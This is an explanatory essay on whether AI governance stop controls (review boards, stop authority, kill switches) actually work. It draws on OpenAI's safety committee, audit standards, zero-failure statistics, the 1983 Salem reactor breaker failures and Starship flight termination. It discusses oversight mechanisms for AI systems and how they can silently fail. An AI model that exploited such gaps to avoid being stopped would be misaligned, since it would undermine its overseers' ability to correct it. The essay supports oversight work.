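# Testing whether AI governance controls work: stop authority and kill switches

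## What an unused stop control shows

AI governance controls are the rules, offices and technical devices that an organisation or government uses to try to keep artificial intelligence systems within acceptable bounds. Some of these controls are meant to stop a system. A company may give a review board the power to refuse a launch, a regulator may be able to order a product off the market, and engineers may build a switch that cuts a system off from its users. People use these powers far less often than most other safeguards. Ordinary traffic tests a spam filter thousands of times a day, but a power to shut down a company's main product may go unused for years, and in that time nobody learns from experience whether it works.

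Consider a company whose AI review board must approve every new system before customers can use it. The board's charter allows it to pause, restrict or reject any system. It has met every month for several years and has approved every system. Managers might cite that record as a sign that the company builds safe systems, while a critic might cite it as a sign that the board is a rubber stamp. The record alone can't refute either claim.

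OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a four-person panel led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt the release of a new AI system that it finds unsafe. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, asked Kolter whether the panel had ever had to halt or mitigate a release. Kolter declined to answer, saying that the panel's proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether it had ever intervened, although the attorneys general of California and Delaware had just made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure as a business. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit that has often criticised the company, told O'Brien that some of the commitments could matter a great deal or could be "just the words on paper", and that it was too early to know which.

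Some terms from safety engineering make the question more exact. *Stop authority* is the recognised power of a person or body to pause, restrict or remove a system. A *kill switch* is the technical means of carrying out a stop. A board may have stop authority without a kill switch, while an engineer with the right password can stop a system without having the authority to do so. A *demand* is an occasion when somebody ought to use the stop. A *failure on demand* occurs when nobody uses the stop on such an occasion, or when somebody uses it and it does not work. A *spurious stop* is one that nobody needed.

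A stop should also leave the system in a *safe state*, a condition in which it does no further harm. "Off" is a safe state for a chatbot that drafts advertising copy, but for software that routes ambulance calls, it is safe only if people are ready to route the calls by hand.

In these terms, we need to know how often the board would fail on demand. That rate is the number of failures divided by the number of demands, and a list of approvals contains neither number.

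### The five steps of a stop

For a stop to work, several things have to go right in order, and it can fail at any of them. Suppose a lender uses an AI model to screen loan applications, and an update has made the model reject creditworthy applicants from one region.

1. Someone notices the hazard. Complaints or monitoring figures have to reach a person who understands what they mean.
2. Someone with stop authority decides to use it. That person has to be reachable, has to know that the decision is theirs, and has to accept the lost business. Some bodies fix in advance the result that will trigger a stop, as the monitors of clinical trials do, so that less depends on nerve at the time.
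3. Someone sends the stop. The order has to reach the staff or the software that can carry it out, and the passwords and permissions have to be current.
4. The stop takes effect everywhere. The model may run in two data centres, on an old installation in a branch office and inside a partner's app. A stop that misses one of them leaves some applicants exposed.
5. The system stays stopped until someone clears it. An automatic restart can bring the model back within minutes, and so can a team that never heard about the order.

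If a stop requires five independent steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole stop succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and fails about two times in five. To reach 90% overall, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, the chain's success rate could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It is 50% if no two steps ever fail on the same occasion, because the five 10% failure rates then add up. It is 90% if a single cause makes all five steps fail together every time, and it can't be higher because the chain can't succeed more often than its least reliable step.

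A backup gives less protection if it can fail for the same reason as the control it backs up. Suppose the lender has two kill switches, each of which fails one time in ten when used. If the failures are independent, both switches fail one time in a hundred. But if both rely on the same login service, and outages of that service cause all the failures, both fail one time in ten, and the second switch adds nothing. When one fault disables several supposedly independent safeguards, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*.

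The review board's meetings exercise only the first two steps in the chain, noticing a hazard and deciding what to do about it. The members have never decided on a stop, so even a hundred approvals have not tested whether anyone can send a stop order, make it reach every copy of a system, or keep the system down when a product team wants it back.

The early steps may also depend on people outside the board. Under OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the company's leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, so what the committee can notice depends partly on what the leadership tells it. Calvin's optimism about the committee rested partly on whether it could hire its own staff. Kolter's description of the committee's powers bears on the deciding and the sending. He told O'Brien that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations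 are met". Somebody else has to comply with a request, and an outsider cannot tell from the word how the company would treat one it disliked.

### Four explanations for an empty record

The board's unbroken run of approvals has at least four possible explanations. Perhaps no system warranted a stop. Developers may have fixed or withdrawn bad proposals before the board voted. The board may have failed to recognize unacceptable systems, or approved them anyway. Or somebody may have tried to stop a system, but the attempt failed or was never recorded. The approvals would look the same in all four cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from other documents.

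| What happened | Records that would support it | Records that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing warranted a stop | Checks after launch, by people outside the product team, that find no serious harm | Complaints, recalls or emergency patches soon after approval |
| Developers fixed or withdrew bad proposals earlier | Dated drafts with a reviewer's objection and the change that followed; a list of withdrawn proposals with reasons | Proposals that reached the vote exactly as their developers first wrote them |
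| The board missed cases or waved them through | Later harms that the board's own papers foretold; approvals of cases that a tester knew to be unacceptable | Minutes with hard questions and with conditions that somebody later checked |
| A stop failed or went unrecorded | Server logs or staff messages that show an attempt with no matching entry in the minutes | Switch logs and minutes that agree entry by entry |

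A stop control may look unused because of what the secretary counts as a stop. Stop authority covers restricting a system as well as removing it, so a board that approved a system "subject to" a change in who may use it has used that authority, even if the minutes list the outcome as an approval. Someone should read the conditions attached to approvals before concluding that the board has never used its stop authority.

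The strongest defence of a board that has never stopped a system is that good early work makes stops rare. A developer who consults the reviewers at the design stage can fix a fault easily, whereas a rejection at the end wastes months. After a few hard conversations, developers also learn what the board will not accept and stop proposing it. The power to stop a system may then have most of its effect without being used, because people who expect a refusal change their plans first. On this view, a formal stop is partly a sign of an earlier failure, and the most influential board in an industry could have made the fewest stops. Judging boards by the number of stops they make would also do harm. Members who needed a stop to show for the year would block a sound system, and well-run teams would look worse than careless ones.

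That argument is sound as far as it goes, and an absence of stops does not by itself show an absence of control. But early work leaves traces. If developers changed their plans because of the board, there should be dated records of earlier drafts, objections and abandoned projects. A company that claims the benefit of early correction but can produce none of these has offered only a hypothesis about its board. The argument also does not cover the later steps. Even if the early process works well, nobody has sent a stop or checked that it reaches every copy. The demands that remain after good early work are also likely to be the ones that developers did not foresee, which are probably harder to notice than the average fault.

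It is harder to tell whether a board missed cases it should have stopped or had none to stop, because a missed case leaves no record. One way to find out is for a tester to slip a deliberately unacceptable case, called a *seeded case*, into normal review and see whether the reviewers stop it. The tester already knows the case should be stopped, so there is no need to wait for harm to reveal a miss.

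A failed stop attempt should be the easiest of the four histories to find, provided that somebody looks beyond the board's minutes. If an engineer asked for a pause on a Friday night and got no reply, the only record may be a message in a chat channel.

A body such as OpenAI's committee could keep the details of individual models confidential and still publish how many releases it reviewed, how many delays it asked for and how many releases changed as a result. Those counts would give outsiders a record to examine, though they would not establish that the committee's judgments were right.

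### How auditors treat a control that never operated

Accountants face a more routine version of this problem. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its *AS 2201* (2007), which covers audits of a company's controls over financial reporting, distinguishes *design effectiveness* from *operating effectiveness*. A control has design effectiveness if it would meet its objective when carried out as described by people with the necessary authority and competence. It has operating effectiveness if records of its use show that it worked over a period. To test operating effectiveness, the auditor checks whether the control is operating as designed and whether the person who performs it has the necessary authority and competence.

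A review board's charter shows much of the board's design, including who may stop a system, on what grounds and by what vote. It contains no evidence that the members have ever stopped one, or that the engineers would obey them.

PCAOB also ranks the kinds of test by the evidence they ordinarily produce, from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control, which means carrying it out afresh. Asking alone is not enough to support a conclusion that a control is effective. By that ranking, an interview with a committee's chair is the weakest kind of evidence. For the review board, the strongest test would be to give an old case to a second panel without telling its members the outcome, or to put a seeded case before the board itself.

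Three other rules in the standard apply to stop controls with little change. Auditors should vary their tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them. They need less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. And the severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect an error, and on how large that error could be, even if none has occurred. Under this last rule, a company cannot defend an untested kill switch by pointing out that nothing has gone wrong.

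Most financial controls run often enough to give auditors a sample to test. Auditors of technology suppliers more often find controls that had no occasion to run. They report under SOC 2, a framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) for examining a service company's controls over security and related matters. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, obtained an opinion on the design of the controls around one of its platforms as of 1 August 2025, but not on their operation (*2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report*, 2025). The AICPA's guide to SOC 2 examinations has a paragraph titled "Controls That Did Not Need to Operate During the Period", according to the contents list at the bookseller World of Books.

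minware's *SOC 2 Type II Report* (2025) shows how auditors report a control that was never needed. It covers the twelve months to 30 September 2025 at a small company that analyses the work of software teams. One control requires staff to document, assess and monitor every reported security problem until they resolve it. The auditors, CBIZ CPAs, read the response plan, found no incidents on the company's list, and recorded "Control did not operate". They used the same words for the control that removes a departing employee's access, since nobody had left. Another control requires a yearly tabletop exercise of the incident procedures, which the auditors inspected and noted no exceptions. The report therefore shows that the company rehearsed its response but never had to use it, and it does not count the rehearsal as use.

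CBIZ CPAs nevertheless gave a clean overall opinion, concluding that the controls "operated effectively" throughout the period. A paragraph of emphasis warned that some controls had not operated and so had not been tested, but it named only the criterion on disposing of equipment. A minware customer who read the opinion and skipped the tables would not learn that the handling of real incidents had gone untested all year. Strike Graph's *Attestation of Non-Occurrence*, a help page for companies preparing for such audits, says that a control with no occasion to operate is not a failure and does not hurt the report's conclusion. Strike Graph has a commercial interest in reassuring its customers, but the minware report supports its claim. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* describes practitioners who fear that vendors of faster and cheaper SOC reports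 are eroding trust in such reports.

The claim that "no security incidents occurred" is also hard to confirm. The auditors could check a list of employees to confirm that no one had left, and a departure is hard to overlook. But their list of incidents contained only those that somebody noticed, so it would have looked the same if staff had missed an intrusion. A review board's record has the same weakness. "No system warranted a stop" usually means that no one identified a system that did, and the people responsible for identifying one are the people being examined.

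The auditors' practice still improves on how people usually discuss unused powers, because it records an unused control as a separate result instead of a pass or a fail. Auditors using it on the review board would report one finding on the charter, another on any rehearsals, and "did not operate" for the stop itself.

### The arithmetic of silence

A record with no stops counts more against a board the more reviews it covers and the more bad systems the board was likely to see. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the systems a board reviews deserve stopping and that a sound board catches 80% of those. A sound board then has a 4% chance (0.05 × 0.8) of stopping any given system, so its chance of stopping nothing in *n* independent reviews is 0.96^n. That is 66% for ten reviews and 1.7% for a hundred. For a board that never stops anything, the chance is 100% in both cases.

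The table adds two boards. One is weak and catches only 20% of bad systems. The other is as sound as the original board, but good early work has cut the share of bad systems that reach it from 5% to 0.5%.

| Reviews | Sound board | Weak board | Sound board after good early work | Board that never stops anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| 20 | 44% | 82% | 92% | 100% |
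| 50 | 13% | 61% | 82% | 100% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 37% | 67% | 100% |

Ten approvals in a row are therefore almost no evidence that a board is inert. Someone who initially thought the board equally likely to be sound or inert should put the chance that it is inert at 60% after ten reviews without a stop, and at 98% after a hundred. On these assumptions, a sound board's chance of having issued no stops falls below 5% only after 74 reviews, and many companies will not review that many systems in several years.

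The column for good early work shows how far it could explain rare stops. If one system in two hundred is bad, a sound board still has a 67% chance of stopping nothing in a hundred reviews. An observer who began at even odds would then be 60% confident that the board is unsound, the same level reached after only ten reviews when 5% of systems are bad. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the true share is nearer to 5% or 0.5%. Approvals can't settle that, but drafts, objections and withdrawals can help, so a company that keeps them helps protect its board from being judged unfairly.

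These calculations also assume that a sound board never stops a good system, but real reviewers sometimes do. If the board wrongly stopped one good system in twenty, its chance of making no stops in ten reviews would fall from 66% to 40%, and a little over half of its stops would be mistaken. A stop on the record does show that the members are willing to refuse, but it is weaker evidence of good judgment than it looks.

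Seeded cases greatly shorten the wait. A board that catches 80% of bad systems would approve three seeded cases in a row only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). Three such approvals are stronger evidence against the board than a hundred ordinary reviews without a stop, as long as the seeded cases are no harder to spot than real ones.

### What a run of clean drills can establish

For a kill switch, the counterpart of the seeded case is the *proof test*, a planned exercise of a stop control that is meant to reveal faults that stay hidden while it is idle. Suppose that a company drills its switch *n* times and it works every time. If the switch fails with probability *p* on each occasion, the chance of *n* clean drills is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that one cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance has fallen to exactly 5%. Solving for *p* gives

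p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The result for twelve drills is 22%. A company that has tested its kill switch monthly for a year without a fault still cannot rule out, at that level of confidence, that the switch fails more than one in five times it is used.

When *n* is large, the formula comes close to 3/*n*, which is easier to remember. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for use with more than 30 cases. Eypasch and colleagues took the rule from a 1983 paper on whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. They report that it advises looking at the range between zero and the upper limit instead of taking a count of zero as proof of safety.

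| Clean tests | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The first row also applies to seeded cases. A board that correctly stops all three seeded cases may still miss up to 63% of bad systems. Approving all three, however, nearly disproves a board's claim to catch 80%. The PCAOB likewise asks for less evidence to conclude that a control has failed than to conclude that it works.

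The bound is a limit, and it can mislead anyone who treats it as a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious upper bounds may backfire when people use them in later decisions, and that it is better to state all the available information openly as a starting probability. After twelve drills without a failure, an analyst who started by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely should expect a failure rate of about 7%. The Jeffreys prior, another conventional starting point, gives about 4%. Neither starting point uses any knowledge of the switch. Engineers have reason to estimate a lower rate if they know that the switch shares its design with one that has a long record of use, or a higher one if they know that somebody rewrote its software last month.

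Combining several bounds also compounds their caution. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes this criticism of the rule of three, and it applies to the five steps of a stop. Suppose a company tests each step separately twelve times without a failure. An analyst who assigned the 22% limit to every step and multiplied the five 78% chances of success would conclude that the whole stop might fail 71% of the time. That estimate is far too pessimistic. If the steps are independent, the sixty clean tests together support a limit of 22% for the whole chain, the same as twelve clean end-to-end drills. The end-to-end drills are still preferable because they do not rely on independence and they include the handovers between steps.

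All of this holds only under conditions that real drills often break. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, requires independent trials, just two possible outcomes for each trial, and a constant probability. Drills that the same engineer runs at the same quiet hour are not independent trials of what would happen at night with that engineer on holiday. A stop that reaches 97 servers out of 100 falls between success and failure, so the company has to decide beforehand how to score it. The probability changes whenever somebody alters the software, the permissions or the staff rota, so last year's drills may not describe the current switch. The interval between drills matters as well as their number, because a fault that arises the day after a drill stays hidden until the next one.

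## Reactor trip breakers: Salem, 1983

The trip system of a nuclear reactor is a kill switch that is almost always idle, and the plant's accident analyses assume that it will work. At Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey, both breakers that should have shut the reactor down failed to open automatically on 22 February 1983 and again on 25 February. Nobody recognised the first failure until after the second. Staff had serviced the breakers in January, and both had worked on 20 February.

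### How a reactor trips

In a pressurised-water reactor such as Salem's, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, which make steam for the turbine. Rods that absorb neutrons control the chain reaction. Electric power holds the rods up. If the power is lost, they fall into the core and shut the reactor down. The fuel still gives off heat afterwards, so the plant reaches a safe state only if water keeps flowing to the steam generators.

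Sensors measure conditions such as the water level in the steam generators, and independent channels carry the readings to logic circuits. When the readings show an unsafe condition, the logic sends a trip signal to two circuit breakers. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the breakers are in series on the power supply to the rods, so opening either one drops the rods.

Each breaker had two devices that could open it. An *undervoltage trip attachment* acts when its coil loses power, and a *shunt trip attachment* acts when its coil receives power. The staff review of the plant in *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983), sent to the NRC's commissioners, explains that the automatic signal reached only the undervoltage attachment. The operators' manual control operated both attachments.

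The undervoltage design protects against electrical faults, because a cut wire or a dead power supply also trips the reactor. But mechanical faults can still stop the breaker from opening. A small latch has to release and a lever has to lift the breaker's trip bar, and friction can prevent either.

### Two failures in four days

On 22 February the operators were starting up Unit 1 and had reached 20% power when they saw the water level in the steam generators falling fast. They tripped the reactor by hand. According to the NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1983) for that day, the automatic system had sent a trip signal about three seconds earlier, but neither breaker had opened.

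The rods fell and the reactor shut down, so the event looked like any other manual trip. According to a later NRC analysis of the two events, the investigation focused on why the operators had needed to trip the reactor and did not reveal the breaker failure. The plant then restarted with both breakers still defective.

Three days later, at 12% power, the water level fell again and the automatic signal again failed to open either breaker. This time 25 seconds passed before the operators tripped the reactor by hand, and the failure was obvious. An NRC team arrived the next day. In response to its questions, the utility reviewed the computer's printout of events for 22 February and found that the breakers had also failed to open on the automatic signal that day.

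The manual trips worked because they also powered the shunt attachments. Regulations did not require those devices to be safety-grade, and the plant's safety analysis did not rely on them. If the rods had stayed up in a more severe event, the rising pressure could have ruptured the reactor's cooling system, a danger that the NRC's *Issue 75 Generic Implications ATWS Events Salem Nuclear Plant* describes.

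On 22 February the automatic trip failed on demand, and the manual trip then worked. A list of outcomes would have counted this as a successful shutdown. The printout contained evidence of the failure, but someone had to compare the time of the signal with the time the breakers opened. An automatic control's failure can be missed in the same way wherever a person acts at nearly the same moment as the control.

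### What maintenance had missed

The plant had no written procedure for maintaining the trip breakers, and its staff had done no preventive maintenance on them since they were installed. At Salem's other reactor, Unit 2, a breaker had already failed during a test in August 1982, and one failed to open in a real trip on 6 January 1983. The utility blamed dirt and corrosion in the undervoltage attachment. Workers then cleaned, lubricated and readjusted that attachment and those on Unit 1, supervised by a representative of the manufacturer, Westinghouse.

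That service did not follow Westinghouse's latest recommendations. The work orders also described the breakers as unrelated to safety, so quality assurance staff did not have to review the job. Both breakers then opened correctly on 20 February, which must have looked like proof that the repair had worked.

Investigators had trouble establishing the exact fault because people at the plant had lubricated one of the failed attachments and worked it by hand before Westinghouse received it. Westinghouse found a bent spring and a missing washer, but it could neither confirm nor rule out excessive friction. Nobody could make the failed attachments fail again once workers had lubricated them.

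The NRC's staff and their consultant, the Franklin Research Center, concluded that several causes had combined, including dirt, nicked latch surfaces and more frequent use than the designers had intended. They judged the main cause to be wear, which poor lubrication and maintenance had accelerated. Dircks reported that this explanation was good enough for a restart, subject to further testing.

The plant fitted new attachments. The manufacturer operated each one 25 times before delivery, and the plant tested each at least ten more times after fitting it to its breaker. None failed. Ten clean tests of the complete breaker are weak evidence, because the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, calculated as in the previous section, is still 26%. The NRC's staff also asked for a longer programme of bench tests, and said they would want a detailed justification for anything under 2,000 operations.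 The revised maintenance procedure put 30 minutes between test operations, which was probably wise because rapid use may loosen a sticky latch, so that it passes tests it would have failed after a month of standing still.

### How often to test

More frequent testing shortens the time that a hidden fault can remain. Suppose that such faults arise at a constant rate *λ* per year, and that engineers test the device every *T* years and repair whatever they find. At time *t* after a test, the chance that the device has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to *λt* when that product is small. A demand may come at any moment, so the average chance of failure on demand is the average of *λt* over the whole interval:

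(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2.

The same result follows from a simpler argument. The device has about a *λT* chance of failing between two tests. If it fails, it does so on average halfway through the interval and stays failed for the remaining half.

With a rate of 0.02 a year, or one fault in fifty years, yearly tests give an average failure chance of 1% and monthly tests give 0.08%. This assumes that each test finds every fault. Suppose instead that the tests reach only 60% of the ways in which the device can fail, and that the other 40% go untested for ten years. With yearly tests the average becomes

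0.6 × 0.02 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 0.02 × 10/2 = 0.006 + 0.040 = 4.6%.

| Test interval | Tests find every fault | Tests find 60%; the rest go ten years untested |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1% | 4.6% |
| One month | 0.08% | 4.05% |

If the tests are incomplete, testing monthly instead of yearly removes only about 12% of the risk, while making the yearly test complete removes more than three quarters of it. A plant could therefore test its breakers often and gain little if the tests always left out the same part.

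The Salem breakers show how a test can appear to check a part without doing so. The manual control operates both the shunt attachment and the undervoltage attachment, so a manual test can pass with the undervoltage attachment stuck, because the shunt attachment can open the breaker by itself. Only a test that operates the undervoltage attachment alone can show that the automatic trip will work.

Testing also has drawbacks that the formula omits. Foley, Dean and Hennick's *Closeout of IE Bulletin 85-02* reprints the factors that the NRC told plants to consider when justifying their test intervals, including operators' mistakes during tests, the loss of a backup while a test is under way, and wear from the tests. If each test takes the device out of service for a time *d*, the average unavailability becomes λT/2 + d/T, which is lowest when T = √(2d/λ). For a two-hour test and the same fault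 rate, the best interval is about 55 days and the unavailability is 0.30%. Monthly tests would raise it to 0.36%.

*Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1* (Houston, 1983) passed on material that the NRC's staff could use to judge the utility's proposed schedule for testing the breakers. The formula λT/2 also assumes that a fault persists until a test reveals it and that the repair then removes it. Neither assumption is safe for a latch that sticks only some of the time. Under the formula, the successful trip on 20 February would have restarted the test interval, but both breakers failed two days later.

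### Why the second breaker did not help

Two breakers in series should be far more reliable than one, since the reactor trips if either opens. If each has an average failure chance of 1% and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is roughly 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. The true figure depends slightly on test timing. If engineers test both breakers on the same day, both are most likely to be faulty just before the next test, and the average chance of a double failure is λ²T²/3, or 0.013%. Testing them half an interval apart lowers it to 0.008%.

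Common causes matter much more than the timing. Suppose one breaker failure in ten comes from a cause that disables both breakers. Such causes alone produce a double failure on 0.1% of demands (0.1 × 1%), about ten times the independent estimate. A third breaker of the same kind would hardly help if the same causes disabled it too. The remedy is to make these causes rarer or to add a device that they do not disable.

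The two breakers at Salem had the same design and the same history of neglect, and workers had given both the same inadequate service in January. Multiplying their separate failure rates would therefore have badly underestimated the chance of both failing. Each single failure on Unit 2 was also evidence about the other breakers, because the neglect that had let dirt build up in one attachment applied to the others.

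The shunt attachment gave protection because it worked on a different principle and did not depend on the sticking latch. But it was part of the same breaker, so if the breaker's mechanism had jammed, the automatic signal and the manual control would both have failed.

### What the regulator changed

In NUREG-1000, an NRC task force studied the lessons of Salem for other plants. According to NRC minutes of a meeting about the report, it described the event as a common-mode (or common-cause) failure and attributed it to poor maintenance and poor management. One of its main remedies was a separate shutdown system of a different design for Westinghouse reactors. At the meeting, W. Kerr asked how that remedy matched the problem. His question was reasonable, because a plant that neglects its breakers may neglect a new system as well, but equipment of a different design would be less likely to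 fail at the same time for the same reason.

The NRC's letter *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) turned the report's findings into demands on every US operator. ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a foreseeable disturbance after which the reactor fails to trip. Before restarting a plant after any unscheduled shutdown, operators now had to understand what had caused the shutdown and how the safety equipment had responded. Such a review on 22 February would have exposed the first failure. The letter also called for preventive maintenance programmes and for tests after maintenance.

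Other changes dealt with the breaker itself. Westinghouse plants had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt attachment as well, so that either device could open the breaker without an operator. They also had to test the two devices independently.

A failure at another plant showed why maintenance alone was not enough. On 29 October 1985, one of the two breakers at Unit 2 of the D. C. Cook plant in Michigan did not open in a real trip. The other opened and shut the reactor down. The plant had not yet connected the automatic signal to its shunt attachments. Westinghouse had refurbished both breakers four months earlier and fitted new undervoltage attachments. The breaker that failed had operated about 75 times, while the manufacturer's life tests had supported lubrication after 200 operations and replacement after 1,250.

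Five days later, the breaker that had worked failed a stricter test. An undervoltage attachment should exert at least 50 ounces of force, 30 to move the trip bar and 20 as a safety margin. To check the margin, technicians hang a weight on the bar and see whether the attachment can still open the breaker. The breaker that had worked no longer had its 20-ounce margin, and the other had 5 ounces or less. A test that checked only whether the breaker opened would have missed the decline in the one that had worked.

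The NRC ordered Westinghouse plants that lacked the automatic shunt trip to run this test monthly, normally on one breaker at a time. The attachment had to open the breaker three times in a row against a 20-ounce weight. Technicians had to run the test before they lubricated or adjusted anything, which avoided the loss of evidence that had hampered the Salem investigation. If one breaker failed, they had eight hours to test the other. Foley and colleagues judged these measures effective. The NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1992) dropped the separate requirements for life tests and periodic replacement of breakers.

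In 1984 the NRC also adopted a rule on failed trips. The current version, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires pressurised-water reactors made by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox to have a second, independent system for dropping the rods. Westinghouse plants such as Salem do not need one, but like all pressurised-water reactors they must have independent equipment that starts the emergency water supply to the steam generators and stops the turbine, which limits the damage if the rods stay up. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* calls the rule "too little, too late" and argues that other measures had already reduced the hazard.

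Kerr had also complained that NUREG-1000 contained no convincing estimate of how reliable existing trip systems were or should be. Later work addressed the first question. WOG (2000), the group of utilities that own Westinghouse reactors, told the NRC that it had updated its risk model with values from a December 1998 study. The model has separate entries for trip system failure and for rods that fail to drop. Raughley and Lanik (2003), in *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*, examined whether the rule had achieved its purpose.

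To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands at 95% confidence, a plant would need about 30,000 trips without a failure. No single plant has a record that long, so analysts pool records from many plants, estimate failure rates for the parts separately and combine the results. The combined figure depends heavily on their estimate of how often one cause will disable both breakers, and the records contain few double failures on which to base it.

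## Rocket flight termination: Starship, 2023

A large rocket's kill switch is its *flight termination system*, which ends the flight of a vehicle that has gone off course or out of control, to keep it from coming down on people. It usually works by destroying the rocket, so operators can't practice with it the way plant staff can repeatedly open and close a reactor's trip breaker. On 20 April 2023, the system on SpaceX's first full Starship fired its explosive charges, but the rocket then tumbled on in one piece for about 40 seconds.

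### Who may end a flight

On a liquid-propellant rocket, the charges are usually meant to cut open the tanks, so that the engines lose their fuel and the propellant burns or scatters in the air. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which US test ranges share, requires termination to be irrevocable and to leave the vehicle without thrust. Some ranges accept engine shutdown or a parachute instead, if they can tolerate the vehicle hitting the ground intact.

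Even a successful termination leaves falling debris. In July 2011, officials at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California destroyed an unarmed Minuteman missile that had headed inland instead of out over the Pacific. The debris injured no one, but Burton Catledge, a commander there, told Jonathan O'Callaghan for an *Aerospace America* article on the Starship failure that they could not confirm whether anyone was in the area where it fell.

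Traditionally, a safety officer watches the rocket's track and sends the destruct command by radio. The officer works for the range, and the launch company may not activate the destruct system without the range's approval. Stop authority therefore lies outside the company that wants the launch to succeed.

Some rockets now carry a computer that decides whether to terminate the flight by comparing the rocket's track with limits that people loaded before launch. A SpaceX Falcon 9 first flew from Cape Canaveral with such a system in 2017. Brian Hall of NASA told O'Callaghan that a person typically takes three to five seconds to decide, while a computer needs milliseconds. The computer can also keep working after the rocket passes over the horizon, out of reach of the range's antennas. People still decide what counts as a dangerous flight when they write the limits, days or weeks before launch.

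Human officers have made both kinds of error. In February 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B veered off course just after liftoff and crashed near a village. The Chinese government reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds. The rocket had a termination system, but according to Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, China chose not to fire it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. If he is right, the stop failed because of a human decision. In May 2017, a safety officer in New Zealand ended the first test flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after losing contact with it. The company traced the lost contact to a programming error in ground equipment, so the stop was spurious.

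Whether a person or an onboard computer decides to end a flight, the termination system has to work when the rest of the rocket does not. In August 1998 a short circuit upset the guidance computer of a Titan IV about 40 seconds after liftoff, and controllers destroyed the rocket five seconds later. A termination system that relied on that computer might have failed when it was needed. The Range Commanders Council therefore requires that no failure elsewhere in the vehicle can disable the termination system, and that the system has its own main power supply. An onboard computer that ends flights and the tracking equipment that supplies its data have to meet the same condition.

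### Why nobody can test to the required number

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, bases the requirement on the harm a runaway rocket could do. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) uses *conditional expected casualties*, the average number of casualties a particular failure would cause. If any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 casualties on average in areas the operator does not control, the rocket needs a "highly reliable" system under section 450.145 of the federal rules. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a system of reduced reliability is enough. Under eCFR's *Means of compliance*, the FAA will not accept a licence application until it has accepted the operator's method of meeting the stricter requirement.

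The ranges' standard requires reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence, meaning that the evidence should rule out, at that confidence level, a system that fails more than once in a thousand uses. An older FAA rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) used the same figure.

If engineers tried to show this by firing complete systems, the zero-failure formula from the first section would give the number of firings:

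0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2.

They would need 2,995 firings without a failure, and a single failure would raise the total to about 4,740. A system that only just met the standard would have a 5% chance of completing the 2,995 firings without a failure. To have an even chance, its failure rate would have to be less than a quarter of what the standard allows. One successful firing is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 95%.

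No rocket programme could afford thousands of such trials, and the rules do not require them. The 2011 rule required an analysis demonstrating the *predicted* reliability. The Range Commanders Council treats the requirement as met if the system complies with the rest of the standard, which covers design, component tests and checks before flight. The figure of 0.999 is therefore a design target that engineers support by argument, and nobody has measured it on complete systems.

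### What fills the gap

Much of the argument relies on data about individual parts. Engineers can run a receiver or a battery many times and use published failure rates for electronic components. The reliability prediction must cover at least one and a half times the planned flight time. *Qualification tests* push sample units beyond expected flight conditions to check whether the design is sound. *Acceptance tests* check the units that will fly for manufacturing faults. Explosive parts work only once, so manufacturers fire samples from a batch and infer that the rest will behave the same way. That inference fails if the factory changes something, so a component generally needs requalification when its manufacturer moves production or stops it for more than three years.

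Redundancy greatly reduces the testing needed to show that a system is reliable. If a rocket has two complete strings of equipment, either of which can destroy it, and they fail independently, each can fail about 3.2% of the time and the pair will still fail only once in a thousand. Engineers could support that claim with 94 failure-free firings of a single string instead of 2,995 of the pair. As with the Salem breakers, however, a shared cause can make both strings fail together. If shared causes account for one string failure in ten, the pair could fail about 0.4% of the time, four times the allowed rate.

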